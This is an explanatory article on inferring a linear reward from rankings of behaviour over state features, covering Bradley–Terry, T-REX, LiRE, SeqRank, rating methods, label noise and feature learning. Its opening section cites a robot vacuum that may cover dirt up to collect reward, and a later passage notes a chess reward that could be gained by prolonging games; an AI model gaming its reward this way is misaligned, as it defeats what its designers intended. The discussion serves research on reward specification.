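# Learning a reward from ranked behaviour on top of state features, and its place in preference-based reinforcement learning

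## What it means to learn a reward from a ranking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. Somebody has to write the function that produces those numbers, and for many tasks nobody knows how. People can often still rank several attempts at such a task from worst to best. Learning a reward from a ranking means using that ranking to infer a reward function that scores the better attempts higher.

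Highway driving shows why people want such a method. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and choice of lane. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify the weights of that trade-off with any confidence. The numbers that designers do choose may be largely arbitrary. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues) cites work on medical treatment in which a patient's death carried a reward of −60. A badly chosen reward can also lead to unwanted behaviour. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward once its camera detects no more dirt, and that may therefore cover the dirt up.

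### States, features and returns

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard or the speed and lane of every car nearby. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state, sometimes with an element of chance. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through, with or without the actions. A segment is a part of a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Standard reinforcement learning often shrinks later rewards by a discount factor. According to Wirth and colleagues, methods that fit a reward to preferences between trajectories omit this factor because the person judging a run should not have to account for discounting, and because the runs are finite, so their sums cannot grow without limit.

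The features of a state s are a list of k numbers, φ(s), that describe it. In the driving example, one feature could be 1 if the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, and another could be 1 if the car is in the middle lane. The list can be far shorter than the full description of the state. In one of their experiments, Abbeel and Ng divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 square regions with one feature per region, so 64 features covered more than 16,000 states.

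A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results: R(s) = w·φ(s), where w is the list of weights. The feature total of a trajectory τ, written Φ(τ), is the sum of the features over all its states. With a linear reward, the return then takes one line:

R(τ) = Σ w·φ(s) = w·Σ φ(s) = w·Φ(τ), with each sum running over the states s in τ.

The weights are the same in every state, so they factor out of the sum of rewards, and a trajectory's return equals the weights times its feature total. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, use this for speed. They compute each trajectory's feature total once, then score any candidate set of weights with a few multiplications. Likewise, a policy's expected return equals the weights times its expected feature total.

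In an invented example, a passenger watches three ten-second drives, A, B and C, with one state per second, and ranks A above B and B above C. The two features named above have weights of 0.5 for each second in the middle lane and −6 for a collision.

| Drive | Seconds in middle lane | Collisions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 10 | 1 | −1 |

These weights reproduce the passenger's order. Weights of 0.5 and −20 also reproduce it, so the order alone doesn't determine how bad a collision is. Suppose a fourth drive, like A, spends eight seconds in the middle lane and hits nothing, but follows the car ahead at one metre. Its feature total is the same as A's, so its return is too, whatever the weights. No ranking will let a linear reward distinguish the two drives until somebody adds a feature for following distance. The central question about the method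 is how much a single ranking can determine and how much the features have to supply.

Using a summed reward also assumes that a person's judgement of a whole run is made up of separate judgements of single states, each depending only on that state. Wirth and colleagues warn that this decomposition becomes unreliable when the expert does not evaluate runs this way, which can easily happen when the expert knows more about the situation than the state description contains. For example, a passenger might dislike drive C because the driver looked tired, which a sum over lanes and collisions cannot express.

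### The Bradley–Terry model

People make mistakes and change their minds, so most methods do not demand that the reward reproduce every judgement. They assume that a better return makes a favourable judgement more likely. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for comparing players and products in pairs, gives the usual formula. The probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

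P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two returns, and equal returns give one half. In the driving example, the returns of A and B differ by 2.5, so the model gives a probability of about 92% that the passenger prefers A to B. The returns of A and C differ by 5, which raises the probability to about 99%. Some versions multiply the difference by a constant that represents how reliable the judgements are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the formula to the Elo ratings of chess players, because a difference in predicted reward predicts how often a person picks one piece of behaviour over another, just as a difference in ratings predicts how often one player beats another. With a linear reward, the difference in returns is w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)), so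 each comparison provides information about the weights only through the difference between the two feature totals.

The formula compares two items at a time, so a longer ranking has to be split into pairs. A ranking of m items gives m(m − 1)/2 pairwise preferences, because the best item beats m − 1 others, the next beats m − 2, and so on. Brown and colleagues had 12 ranked runs of each Atari game they studied, and hence 66 preferences per game. These preferences are not independent, because the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55, and misplacing one run can affect several pairs at once. The Plackett–Luce model instead treats the whole ranking as a series of choices, each selecting the best item that remains.

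A full ranking assumes that any two items can be compared. Fürnkranz and colleagues require only a partial order, in which some pairs of trajectories cannot be compared. They have in mind tasks with several goals, where one run may be better on one goal and worse on another. A linear reward cannot represent incomparable pairs, since it gives every trajectory a single number and any two numbers can be compared. A judge asked for a full ranking has to settle the conflicts between goals, and Wirth and colleagues note that it is unclear whether experts can reliably convey the extra information that a ranking contains over a single comparison.

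### Preference-based reinforcement learning

Learning a reward from rankings belongs to the wider field of preference-based reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from comparisons of behaviour instead of a numerical reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the field to two groups who introduced the idea independently in 2011. Fürnkranz and colleagues set out their formal framework in an extended version of one group's paper. Their motivating example is chess, where published games use standard symbols to grade moves, from blunder to excellent, and positions, from a decisive advantage for White to one for Black. White would prefer a position marked as giving it the upper hand to one marked as merely better, but the symbols do not quantify the difference. Chess learning programs had ignored these annotations and trained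 on self-play.

Wirth and colleagues sort the field's algorithms by what they learn from the comparisons: a policy, a preference relation or a reward.

A policy can be learned directly, without first modelling what the person wants. One method in the survey assigns a probability to each candidate policy and raises it when the policy's trajectories are closer to the preferred trajectories than to the rejected ones. This requires a measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to define in many tasks. Another method has the expert compare trajectories from pairs of policies and keeps the policies whose trajectories the expert prefers. It needs no distance measure, but it requires a great many answers from the expert because it cannot reuse old ones for new pairs of policies.

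A preference relation is a model that predicts which of two actions the expert would favour in a given state. Fürnkranz and colleagues place it between exact numerical values, which they consider more than an agent needs to act well, and a bare policy, which names one best action but gives no information about the alternatives. Their algorithm trains a model to rank the available actions in each state and builds the next policy from the top-ranked action. Because trajectories may be incomparable, the algorithm cannot compare policies by average return. It uses a form of stochastic dominance instead, in which one policy beats another if, for every trajectory, it is at least as likely to produce one that is as good or better.

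The remaining option is to learn a reward, as methods that fit a ranking on top of state features do. Wirth and colleagues call the learned function a utility to distinguish it from the expert's true reward, which may never be recoverable from the data. The utility only has to lead to the same best policy as the true reward, not match it. Once fitted, it can score new trajectories without further questions to the expert, so ordinary reinforcement learning can take over, but any errors in the utility also pass into the policy. The survey also distinguishes functions that score a single state from functions that estimate everything that will follow from it. Functions that score a single state are easier to transfer to another setting because they do not depend on how the environment behaves or on any particular policy.

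Reward learning has since replaced the other two in most usage. Kaufmann and colleagues describe it as dominant after 2017, and *PrefO2O* (2026) defines preference-based reinforcement learning as learning a reward model from human comparisons. The boundary between this term and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the name familiar from language models, is loose. Kaufmann and colleagues treat reinforcement learning from human feedback as the broader term because it also includes corrections, advice and comments in ordinary language.

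### From hand-written features to networks

Early work defined the reward as a function of hand-written features. Abbeel and Ng assumed such features in 2004, though they learned from an expert's demonstrations rather than from rankings. Functions linear in a list of features were still the most common choice when Wirth and colleagues surveyed the preference literature in 2017. They noted that defining the features takes expert knowledge, so the method shifts the problem to the user.

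In the same year, Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-written list with a deep neural network that computes the reward from raw observations. Their experiments covered simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games without hand-made features, whereas earlier experiments of the same general design had covered small discrete problems or systems with four degrees of freedom. However, the network needed many more comparisons. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) then introduced T-REX, a method that trains a reward network from a ranking alone.

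Researchers soon returned to linear rewards, now using features learned by networks. For Atari games, Brown and colleagues (2020) trained a network to reduce each state to 64 numbers, froze it, and learned only the weights on those numbers. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, also use a reward that is linear in features a network has already learned from data without rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) starts from a small set of generated features and uses preferences to set their weights. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) calls linear rewards a standard and tractable baseline, which makes them convenient but is not evidence that human preferences are linear in any set of features.

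*Improving through Interaction* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, offers a better defence. It says that assuming a linear reward is reasonable because the features can be arbitrarily complex. This is true, but it would justify the assumption for any reward, since the reward itself could be used as a feature. The assumption restricts the reward only once the features are fixed, and it is then reasonable only if those features record what the person cares about.

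### One ranking in advance, or comparisons that continue

Methods also differ in when a person gives their judgements. The person may supply one ranking before training or keep comparing behaviour during it. T-REX uses a single ranking of trajectories from worst to best, and Brown and colleagues stress that nobody has to supervise the policy while it learns. In the generic algorithm that Kaufmann and colleagues set out, a person compares pieces of behaviour that the program selects. The program then updates the reward, trains the policy for a while, and repeats the process with the new behaviour. The 2017 method of Christiano's group works this way.

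Both pairwise comparisons and longer rankings can be collected either in advance or interactively. In the offline setting that Yang and colleagues study, the data are pairwise preferences between segments, but the whole set is fixed in advance and the agent is not allowed to collect new experience. Conversely, a program that repeatedly asks for judgements can ask for rankings of several items at a time. Preference-based reinforcement learning is not limited to interactive methods. Wirth and colleagues describe learning from preferences as typically interactive, but they list half a dozen earlier approaches that used only an initial set of preferences.

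The timing of the judgements determines which behaviour they cover. Training pushes a policy towards whatever the learned reward scores highly, which can lead it into states that appear in none of the ranked trajectories. If the ranking is fixed, the reward in those states depends entirely on how the features generalise from the ranked behaviour to the new behaviour. If the person continues to make comparisons during training, they can see what the policy has begun to do and rank it lower, but they must stay available throughout.

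With a single ranking, the task runs once through the following steps; continued feedback returns from training to the ranking and repeats them.

1. Obtain a ranking of trajectories or states.
2. Choose the state features, or train a network to compute them.
3. Fit the weights so that better-ranked behaviour has a higher return.
4. Measure how much the ranking leaves uncertain, and pick the next comparison if the person can give one.
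5. Test the learned reward on behaviour outside the ranking.
6. Train a policy to maximise it.
7. Reuse the features, with new weights, for other people and tasks.

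## Obtaining the ranking

A judge can rank whole trajectories, segments of them, or single states. Ranking longer items covers more behaviour per judgement but makes it harder to tell which part the judge liked.

### Trajectories, segments and single states

A judge who compares two whole trajectories can consider everything that happened, including how each run ended. However, the two feature totals may differ in every feature, and a single answer does not show which difference mattered. The judge also has to watch both runs to the end and remember one while watching the other.

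Segments are quicker to watch, and a single run supplies many of them, but a segment leaves out what came before and after. In the driving example, suppose drive C has its collision in the tenth second. Its first nine seconds, all in the middle lane, have a return of 4.5, which is higher than drive A's total return. A judge who saw only those nine seconds would have no reason to mark C down.

A program can also derive segment preferences from a ranking of whole runs by giving each segment the rank of its run. T-REX does this to get thousands of training examples from a dozen runs. That rank is wrong for a good stretch within a poor run, such as the one in drive C. Brown and colleagues accepted these errors in most of their Atari games. In Enduro, a racing game, training on short segments did not produce a policy that scored any points, so they compared whole runs instead, keeping only every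 third to sixth frame.

Comparing two single states is quicker still, and it removes the problem of dividing credit over time, because the comparison depends only on φ(s) − φ(s′). However, people tend to judge a state by what they expect to follow, whereas a reward should measure how good it is to be in that state now. The chess annotations that motivated Fürnkranz and colleagues are judgements of this kind, since "a decisive advantage for White" is a forecast of the result. If a program used those grades as rewards, White would receive the reward on every move spent in a winning position, and could get more reward by prolonging the game than by giving checkmate. State rankings are safer for qualities that matter in themselves and are visible at a glance, such as the distance to the car ahead.

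### Sorting by comparison

A ranking most often comes from a person who compares two items at a time. Asking about all 66 pairs among 12 trajectories is unnecessary if the person's preferences are transitive, meaning that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Without ties, 12 trajectories have about 479 million possible orders. No question is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining orders, so no procedure can guarantee a full ranking in fewer than 29 answers.

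Binary insertion, a standard sorting procedure, comes close to that. The judge compares each new item with the middle item of the list so far, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs to, and so on until only one place is left. The second item needs one comparison, the next two need up to two each, the next four up to three each, and the last four up to four each, so ranking 12 items takes at most 33 comparisons.

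Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) build a ranked list of segments in this way in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, LiRE, also lets the judge call two segments equal. The list has groups of equal segments, ordered from worst to best. The judge compares a new segment with one from the middle group. If the two are equal, the new segment joins that group and the search ends. If it is better, the search continues among the groups above, and if it is worse, among the groups below. A segment that matches no group starts a new one where the search ends. LiRE then fits the reward to every pair that the list implies, including ties.

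In Choi and colleagues' experiments, 100 answers produced a list of about 47 segments in roughly nine groups, which implied more than 1,100 pairs. If each answer compared a separate pair, 100 answers would cover 200 segments but give only 100 pairs. LiRE learns about less behaviour but compares each segment with many others. Choi and colleagues argue that this conveys how strong the preferences are, because if A ranks below B and B below C, then C's lead over A must be larger than its lead over B. The order does establish this, but it does not give the size of either lead. The number of segments between two others is a rough guide to how far apart they are only if the sample is spread fairly evenly over good and bad behaviour.

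Choi and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, such as closing a box or pulling a lever. The segments were 25 steps long and came from a fixed dataset. A program acted as the judge, comparing the true rewards of two segments and treating them as equal if the totals, which could reach 250, differed by less than 12.5. LiRE also replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with a simple ratio, so that the chance of preferring A to B is R(A) / (R(A) + R(B)), with all rewards kept positive. The main comparison with separate pairs therefore changes both the ranking and the formula, but their detailed results make it possible to separate the two effects. The success rates below are averages over the eight tasks with 500 answers.

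| Formula and length of reward training | Separate pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 300 passes through the data | 40% | 46% |
| Ratio, 300 passes | 54% | 75% |
| Bradley–Terry, 5,000 passes | 57% | 75% |

Policies trained on the true reward averaged 86%. With short training, the ranked lists add only about five points under Bradley–Terry, and most of the improvement also requires the ratio formula. With longer training, they add 18 points under Bradley–Terry alone. The lists therefore help, but by less than the full jump from 40% to 75%.

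Longer lists helped further. LiRE divides 500 answers among five lists by default, and using a single list instead raised success from 67% to 78% on one button-pressing task. The advantage also depends on a judge who can make fine distinctions. When the simulated judge treated differences of up to 25 as ties, LiRE did about as well on that task as separate pairs with the same formula. The only test with human answers used one of the paper's authors, who gave 200 answers for each method on a single task. Under Bradley–Terry, success rose from 38% with separate pairs to 78% with LiRE. This is encouraging, but the only judge knew what the method was for.

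Sorting has two drawbacks that separate pairs avoid. Each question depends on the previous answer, so several judges cannot work on the same list at once. A wrong answer early in a search also puts the segment in the wrong part of the list, and every pair implied by its position may then be wrong. Nevertheless, when Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the simulated answers, LiRE's performance fell less than that of separate pairs. On the lever task, LiRE did better with 30% of answers reversed than separate pairs did with none reversed.

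SeqRank, which Hwang, Lee and colleagues present in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, requires only one comparison for each new segment and reuses earlier answers where possible. In the sequential version, the judge compares each segment with the one just before it. If the third beats the second and the second beat the first, we can infer that the third beats the first, but if the direction changes, the order of the first and third remains unknown. In the root version, the judge compares each new segment with the best so far. If the new segment wins, it ranks above all the earlier ones, but if it loses, its relation to the rest is unknown. For long sequences, the sequential version yields an average of 1.39 ranked pairs per answer and the root version yields two.

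They tested both versions with continued feedback, using a simulated judge and ten random seeds. On six Meta-World tasks, average success was 66% with separate pairs, 67% with the sequential version and 82% with the root version. On five tasks with simulated walking and running bodies, the sequential version raised the average true reward by 10% and the root version by 29%. More than half of the root version's gain on those five tasks came from one four-legged walker, whose reward rose from 354 to 729.

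Thirty-five people also took part. Five of them trained the reward and policy from scratch with 200 answers, and the root version's average reward was 48% higher than that of separate pairs. On a scale from one to five, participants' average satisfaction was 2.20 with separate pairs and 3.93 with the root version. They said it was convenient to compare new behaviour with their own favourite, presumably because they already knew one of the two clips.

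Choi and colleagues compared LiRE with SeqRank, using the ratio formula for both. With 500 answers, LiRE had an average success rate of 75% and SeqRank 62%. But they used the sequential version of SeqRank, which had done worse than the root version in Hwang and colleagues' tests, so the comparison doesn't show how LiRE would fare against the root version.

### Ratings turned into an order

A judge can instead watch one run at a time and rate it, for example as bad, neutral or good. The ratings put runs from different classes in order, but not runs within the same class. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses such ratings in a method called Ranked Return Regression. At each training step, the program draws one run from every class, so the ratings give the correct order of these runs. It computes each run's return under the current reward,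 converts the returns to ranks, and penalises the squared difference between each run's rank and its rating.

Suppose three runs have ratings of 0, 1 and 2, and the current reward gives them returns of 5, 2 and 9. Their predicted ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. Exact ranks are awkward to train on because they stay constant until two returns swap order, then jump. The method therefore uses a smooth approximation of the ranks, which changes gradually with the returns and gives the training algorithm a direction for adjusting the reward.

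Kharyal and colleagues prove that the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly those that keep the classes in order. The proof assumes that each class corresponds to a range of some true return, that the reward model can represent the true reward, and that the approximate ranks are accurate enough. An earlier rating method pulled all the returns in a class towards the middle of its range, which can rule out the true reward. Ranked Return Regression avoids this problem, but its loss does not distinguish between the many rewards that fit the ratings equally well.

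Ratings take less effort to collect than comparisons because the judge watches one run for each rating but two for each comparison. Kharyal and colleagues also cite user studies in which people found rating less mentally demanding than comparing. However, judges have to keep their scale steady, and a run that seemed good on the first day may look mediocre once better ones appear. The method partly allows for this by letting the number of rating classes change during training. Early on, the judge can use several grades of poor behaviour, which later merge into one.

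In the experiments, a program assigned every rating by sorting true returns into ranges, so the results don't show how well the method works with ratings from people. When feedback continued during training, the method reached higher final returns than an earlier rating method and three comparison-based methods on four of six simulated movement tasks. It learned faster than all of them on three tasks.

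### Orders without a judge

Someone practising a task usually improves, so a program can sometimes rank the attempts by date, treating later ones as better. Brown and colleagues tried this with simulated robots learning to move forward. They recorded a trajectory after every five training updates and kept only the poorer ones. They ran T-REX twice on each set, ranking the trajectories once by true return and once by recording time.

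The time order worked about as well as the true order. Each order produced a policy that travelled further than the best recorded attempt in seven of eight test conditions, and the time order gave the longer distance in four of the eight. In the condition with the poorest attempts, a two-legged runner travelled 51 units with the time order and 47 with the true order, compared with 13 in the best attempt. A one-legged hopper travelled only 11 units with the time order and 15 with the true order, but its best attempt was below 4.

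These conditions were favourable because the learner was training on the true reward and so was likely to improve. Ranking by date counts any change over time as an improvement. If a person becomes faster with practice but also more careless, the ranking counts the carelessness as an improvement too.

D-REX, a follow-up to T-REX, creates a ranking without human comparisons by adding noise. It trains a policy to imitate unranked demonstrations, then runs that policy several times while replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks the runs by how random they are, with the least random highest. This assumes that more random behaviour is worse on average, which is plausible as long as the imitating policy is clearly better than chance. If the imitation has already failed, extra noise cannot make it much worse and the order means little. Even when the assumption holds, the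 ranking only shows ways of getting worse than the demonstrator, so what would count as an improvement has to be extrapolated from that trend.

The comparison below covers sources of a ranking for 12 trajectories without ties. The SeqRank averages assume the trajectories arrive in random order.

| Source of the order | Answers needed | Pairs ordered, out of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing every pair | 66 | 66 |
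| Binary insertion | at most 33 | 66 |
| SeqRank, sequential version | 11 | about 15 on average |
| SeqRank, root version | 11 | about 18 on average |
| Ratings, with four runs in each of three classes | 12 | 48 |
| Time of production or amount of added noise | 0 | 66 |

Ratings make runs comparable even if nobody has seen them together, because the judge applies the same scale to every run. Rankings produced without asking a judge are complete, but their accuracy depends entirely on the assumption behind them.

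### Errors in the ranking

Brown and colleagues found that T-REX continued to perform well on the hopper task until around 15% of the trajectory pairs were ranked in the wrong order. They sorted nine poor trajectories by true return, which gave 36 pairs, and then added errors by swapping randomly chosen neighbours in the list. The 15% threshold, about five of the 36 pairs, is based on performance averaged over nine runs at each noise level.

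That figure applies only to errors that swap neighbours in the ranking. These swaps mostly involve trajectories with similar returns, so they do little harm to the learned reward. Placing the worst run above the best would be a more serious error, even though it is also only one wrong pair.

Human answers were much less accurate. Brown and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to watch pairs of Atari runs and say which performed better. They collected six answers for each pair, took the most common one, and dropped pairs where the vote was tied or most workers were unsure. That left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs per game. They report that these labels were 63% to 88% accurate, although their detailed results also list Enduro at 59%.

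| Game | Correct labels | Best ranked run | Policy trained on the crowd's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% | 32 | 253 |
| Space Invaders | 85% | 600 | 1,005 |
| Seaquest | 80% | 600 | 655 |
| Pong | 80% | −6 | −13 |
| Hero | 78% | 13,235 | 2.5 |
| Q*bert | 76% | 800 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 63% | 1,332 | 3,457 |
| Enduro | 59% | 84 | 0.03 |

With the crowd's labels, the policies beat the best ranked run in five of the eight games. These scores are the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. In Hero, the policy also failed with the true ranking, so its failure is not evidence against the crowd's labels. In Enduro and Pong, the policies beat the best run with the true ranking but fell below it with the crowd's labels.

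Label accuracy alone does not predict these results. Only Breakout had fewer than 15% of its labels wrong, yet four other games also succeeded. Beam Rider did well with 37% of its labels wrong, while Pong did badly with 20%. Games differ in how easy they are to learn, but it probably also matters which pairs the workers got wrong, not just how many.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, study errors that depend on what the judge is looking at. Judges may slip more often when two runs look alike, when an important detail is hard to see, or when jerky movement makes a run difficult to assess. Their model of a fallible judge helps to explain why such errors can do more harm than random ones. Let P be the probability that a careful judge prefers the better of two runs, and N the probability that the answer then gets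 reversed. The better run wins with probability

P(1 − N) + (1 − P)N.

If P is above one half and N is below one half, this probability is also above one half. If N is the same low number for every pair, errors make the preferences look weaker but do not reverse any of them, and collecting more answers reveals the right order. In the driving example, a passenger prefers A to B 92% of the time. Reversing one answer in five at random lowers that to 75%, which still ranks A above B.

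Now suppose that drive B includes some abrupt steering, which passengers tend to mistake for skill, so 70% of their answers about such pairs are reversed. A then beats B only 33% of the time. Collecting more answers makes the wrong order look more certain, and a majority vote does not help because most voters make the same mistake. If abrupt steering is one of the features, the fit can give it a positive weight. The average error rate across all pairs may still be low, because passengers judge the other pairs correctly.

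Such errors are also harder to filter out. A program can flag a random reversal because it tends to conflict with what the other answers imply, but errors tied to a feature are consistent with one another and look like a genuine preference. Li and colleagues tested RIME, a method for detecting and removing random reversals, on three simulated bodies with 10% to 40% of answers wrong. Feature-dependent errors significantly reduced its performance in some settings, and methods with no filter did better than RIME in most settings. They also found that language models acting as judges make similar errors.

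The damage did not occur in every case. When the errors depended on how forcefully a simulated walker moved its joints, RIME detected them more easily than random errors, and the difference grew with the number of errors. Some simulated judges also erred more than a real person would. One reversed every answer about the pairs whose predicted returns were closest, whereas a person who cannot tell two runs apart would still guess right about half the time.

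## Choosing or learning the state features

In the earlier driving example, no ranking could teach the reward to score two drives differently if they differed only in following distance, because no feature recorded it. The same is true of anything else the features omit, so the choice of features limits every later step.

### What the features leave out

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) studies driving preferences in a simulator with two cars. The reward applies to one car, while the other always starts in the right-hand lane and moves into the middle lane. Four hand-written features describe each state: the car's position in its lane, its speed, its heading and how well it avoids the other car. Avoidance is −exp(−(7Δx² + 3Δy²)), where Δx is the sideways gap between the cars and Δy is the gap along the road.

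Suppose the car is driving straight down the middle lane at full speed, and the other car is still in the right-hand lane. The other car is about three lane widths ahead in one state and the same distance behind in another.

| Feature | Other car ahead | Other car behind |
|---|---|---|
| Position in lane | 1 | 1 |
| Speed | 0 | 0 |
| Heading | 1 | 1 |
| Avoidance | −0.39 | −0.39 |

A passenger would probably rather have the other car behind, since it is about to change lanes. But squaring Δy removes its sign, so the two states have identical features, and their rewards would stay equal however many judgements favoured being in front.

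As Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the features limit which rewards a method can learn, even if the function on top is a neural network rather than a weighted sum. Either function must give the same reward to two states with identical features.

Katz's group ran into this limit when they let a network learn an extra feature. The network's inputs included the distance between the cars but not which one was in front, so it could not represent a preference for being ahead. For one participant, the learned feature was highest just to the left of the other car, decreased close to it, and had identical values in front and behind. After the researchers added an input that depends on which car is ahead, the retrained network gave higher values to being in front. The extra input did not have the same effect for every participant.

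An omitted feature can also distort the weights on the others. Suppose a passenger ranks runs that overtake above runs that do not, and the overtaking runs also stay closer to full speed. If the features include speed but not overtaking, the fit reproduces the ranking by raising the weight on speed. A policy trained on that reward will hold full speed even where the passenger gains nothing from it.

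A single ranking is rarely enough to show that a feature is missing. If a judge places two runs with equal feature totals far apart, the judge may instead have made a mistake. Repeating the comparison helps, because random mistakes would favour each run about half the time.

Features can also contain the right information in a form that a linear reward cannot use. If the only feature for position is the distance from the left edge of the road, a linear reward can favour driving further left or further right, but not staying in the middle. A network on top of that feature could learn to favour the middle, but it could not recover information missing from the features.

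### Hand-written features

A short hand-written list of features needs little data, because there are only a few weights to learn from the rankings, and a person can understand what each weight means. However, each feature's formula also assumes something about what is good. In Katz's simulator, the speed feature is −(v − 1)², where v = 1 is full speed, and the weights cannot be negative. The reward therefore always peaks at full speed. If a passenger prefers four-fifths of full speed, no weight on speed, however low, will make that the best choice.

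Katz and colleagues note that an earlier study in the same simulator found almost indistinguishable best trajectories for all its participants. Either the participants wanted the same kind of driving, or the features could not express their differences. To find out which, they added one learned feature to the four hand-written ones. A small neural network computes it from the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car. Training adjusts the network and the five feature weights together, so that the total reward predicts each person's answers under the Bradley–Terry model.

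Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of trajectories. The first 70 answers were used to train the network, and the other 30 to select the best of 40 training attempts. All 15 drivers then judged the same 75 further pairs. The extra feature made predictions on these pairs more accurate for 14 of the 15, by 2% to 21%. The gains were small for drivers whose answers the hand-written features already predicted well. With the extra feature, the best trajectories also differed more from driver to driver, which suggests that the original features had missed some real differences between them.

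The exception was the driver whose preferences the hand-written features had predicted best. Adding the learned feature did not improve the predictions for this person, and the resulting trajectory was the only one that failed to stay on the road and avoid collisions. The test probably understates such problems, because all 75 pairs showed driving that was optimal for some weighting of the hand-written features, and so included little of the strange behaviour that a faulty learned feature might favour.

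### Features from a network trained on the preferences

Features can also come from the ranking itself. The designer trains a reward network on the ranking, as in T-REX, then removes its last layer, freezes the other layers and uses their output as features. This needs no extra data, and a linear reward on these features can fit the ranking at least as well as the original network did, because that network's last layer was also linear.

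Features learned from a ranking may keep only what separated the better runs from the worse ones. If every good drive took place in daylight, image brightness would be enough to fit the ranking, and the network would not need to represent following distance. Brown and colleagues warn that features trained on few preferences may overfit and miss what matters to the true reward.

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well such features transfer to new preferences in *SIRL*. In their main simulation, a robot arm moved over a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby. Each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers, but the simulated judges' preferences depended on only four things: the arm's height above the table, whether it held its load upright, and its distance from the laptop and from the person. The researchers trained networks on up to 1,000 preferences and then used them as starting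 points for learning 20 new rewards.

A randomly initialised network was often a better starting point than one trained on the original preferences. All the networks kept training on the new preferences. The random one had to learn everything from these, but it did not start with misleading features. Dividing the original preferences among more judges did not reliably help. In a simpler grid world, features trained on 50 simulated judges represented the true features less accurately than an untrained network did, because each judge supplied only a small share of the answers.

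This evidence concerns reusing features for different preferences. Preference-trained features can work well for the task that produced the ranking, as Brown and colleagues' Atari tests show.

### Self-supervised training

In self-supervised training, a network learns to predict one part of the data from another, so it needs no judge. Brown and colleagues used four self-supervised tasks to train the network that produces their 64 Atari features, on the same 12 runs they used to learn the reward. Each state was a stack of four consecutive frames.

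| Task | What the network receives | What it predicts | What the features must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | Features of two consecutive states | The action between them | How the player's own piece moves |
| Forward dynamics | Features of a state, and the action | What comes next | Short-term changes in the surroundings |
| Temporal distance | Features of two states from one run | The number of steps between them | Long-term progress |
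| Variational autoencoding | Features of one state | The frames they came from | Everything visible |

In Breakout, the player moves a bat to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Inverse dynamics requires only the position of the bat, because the actions move only the bat. Forward dynamics also requires the ball, and temporal distance requires something that changes over the whole game, such as the number of bricks left. The autoencoder has to rebuild the entire image, so a small ball contributes little to its total error even if the outcome of the game depends on it.

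One task can therefore preserve information that another loses. In Brown and colleagues' Space Invaders experiments, the autoencoder's reconstructed images showed the enemy ships but seemed to omit the player's ship. They suspect that the 64 features still encode the player's ship, because the inverse dynamics task needs it.

In practice, the forward dynamics task predicts the features of later states, not their images. If trained on this task alone, the network could predict perfectly by giving every state the same features, which would make them useless. The other tasks rule this out, because the network could not identify actions, measure time or rebuild images from identical features.

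For every task except autoencoding, a single linear layer makes the prediction from the features. This pushes the network to store information in a form that a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of the features, can use.

None of the four self-supervised tasks distinguishes good states from bad ones, so Brown and colleagues added a fifth task: predicting which of two runs ranks higher. They trained the features on the ranking task alone, on the other four alone, and on all five together. Each time, they then froze the features, inferred the weights from the ranking and trained two policies on the resulting rewards. The scores below are for the better of the two policies, averaged over 30 games.

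| Game | Best ranked run | Ranking task only | Self-supervised tasks only | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

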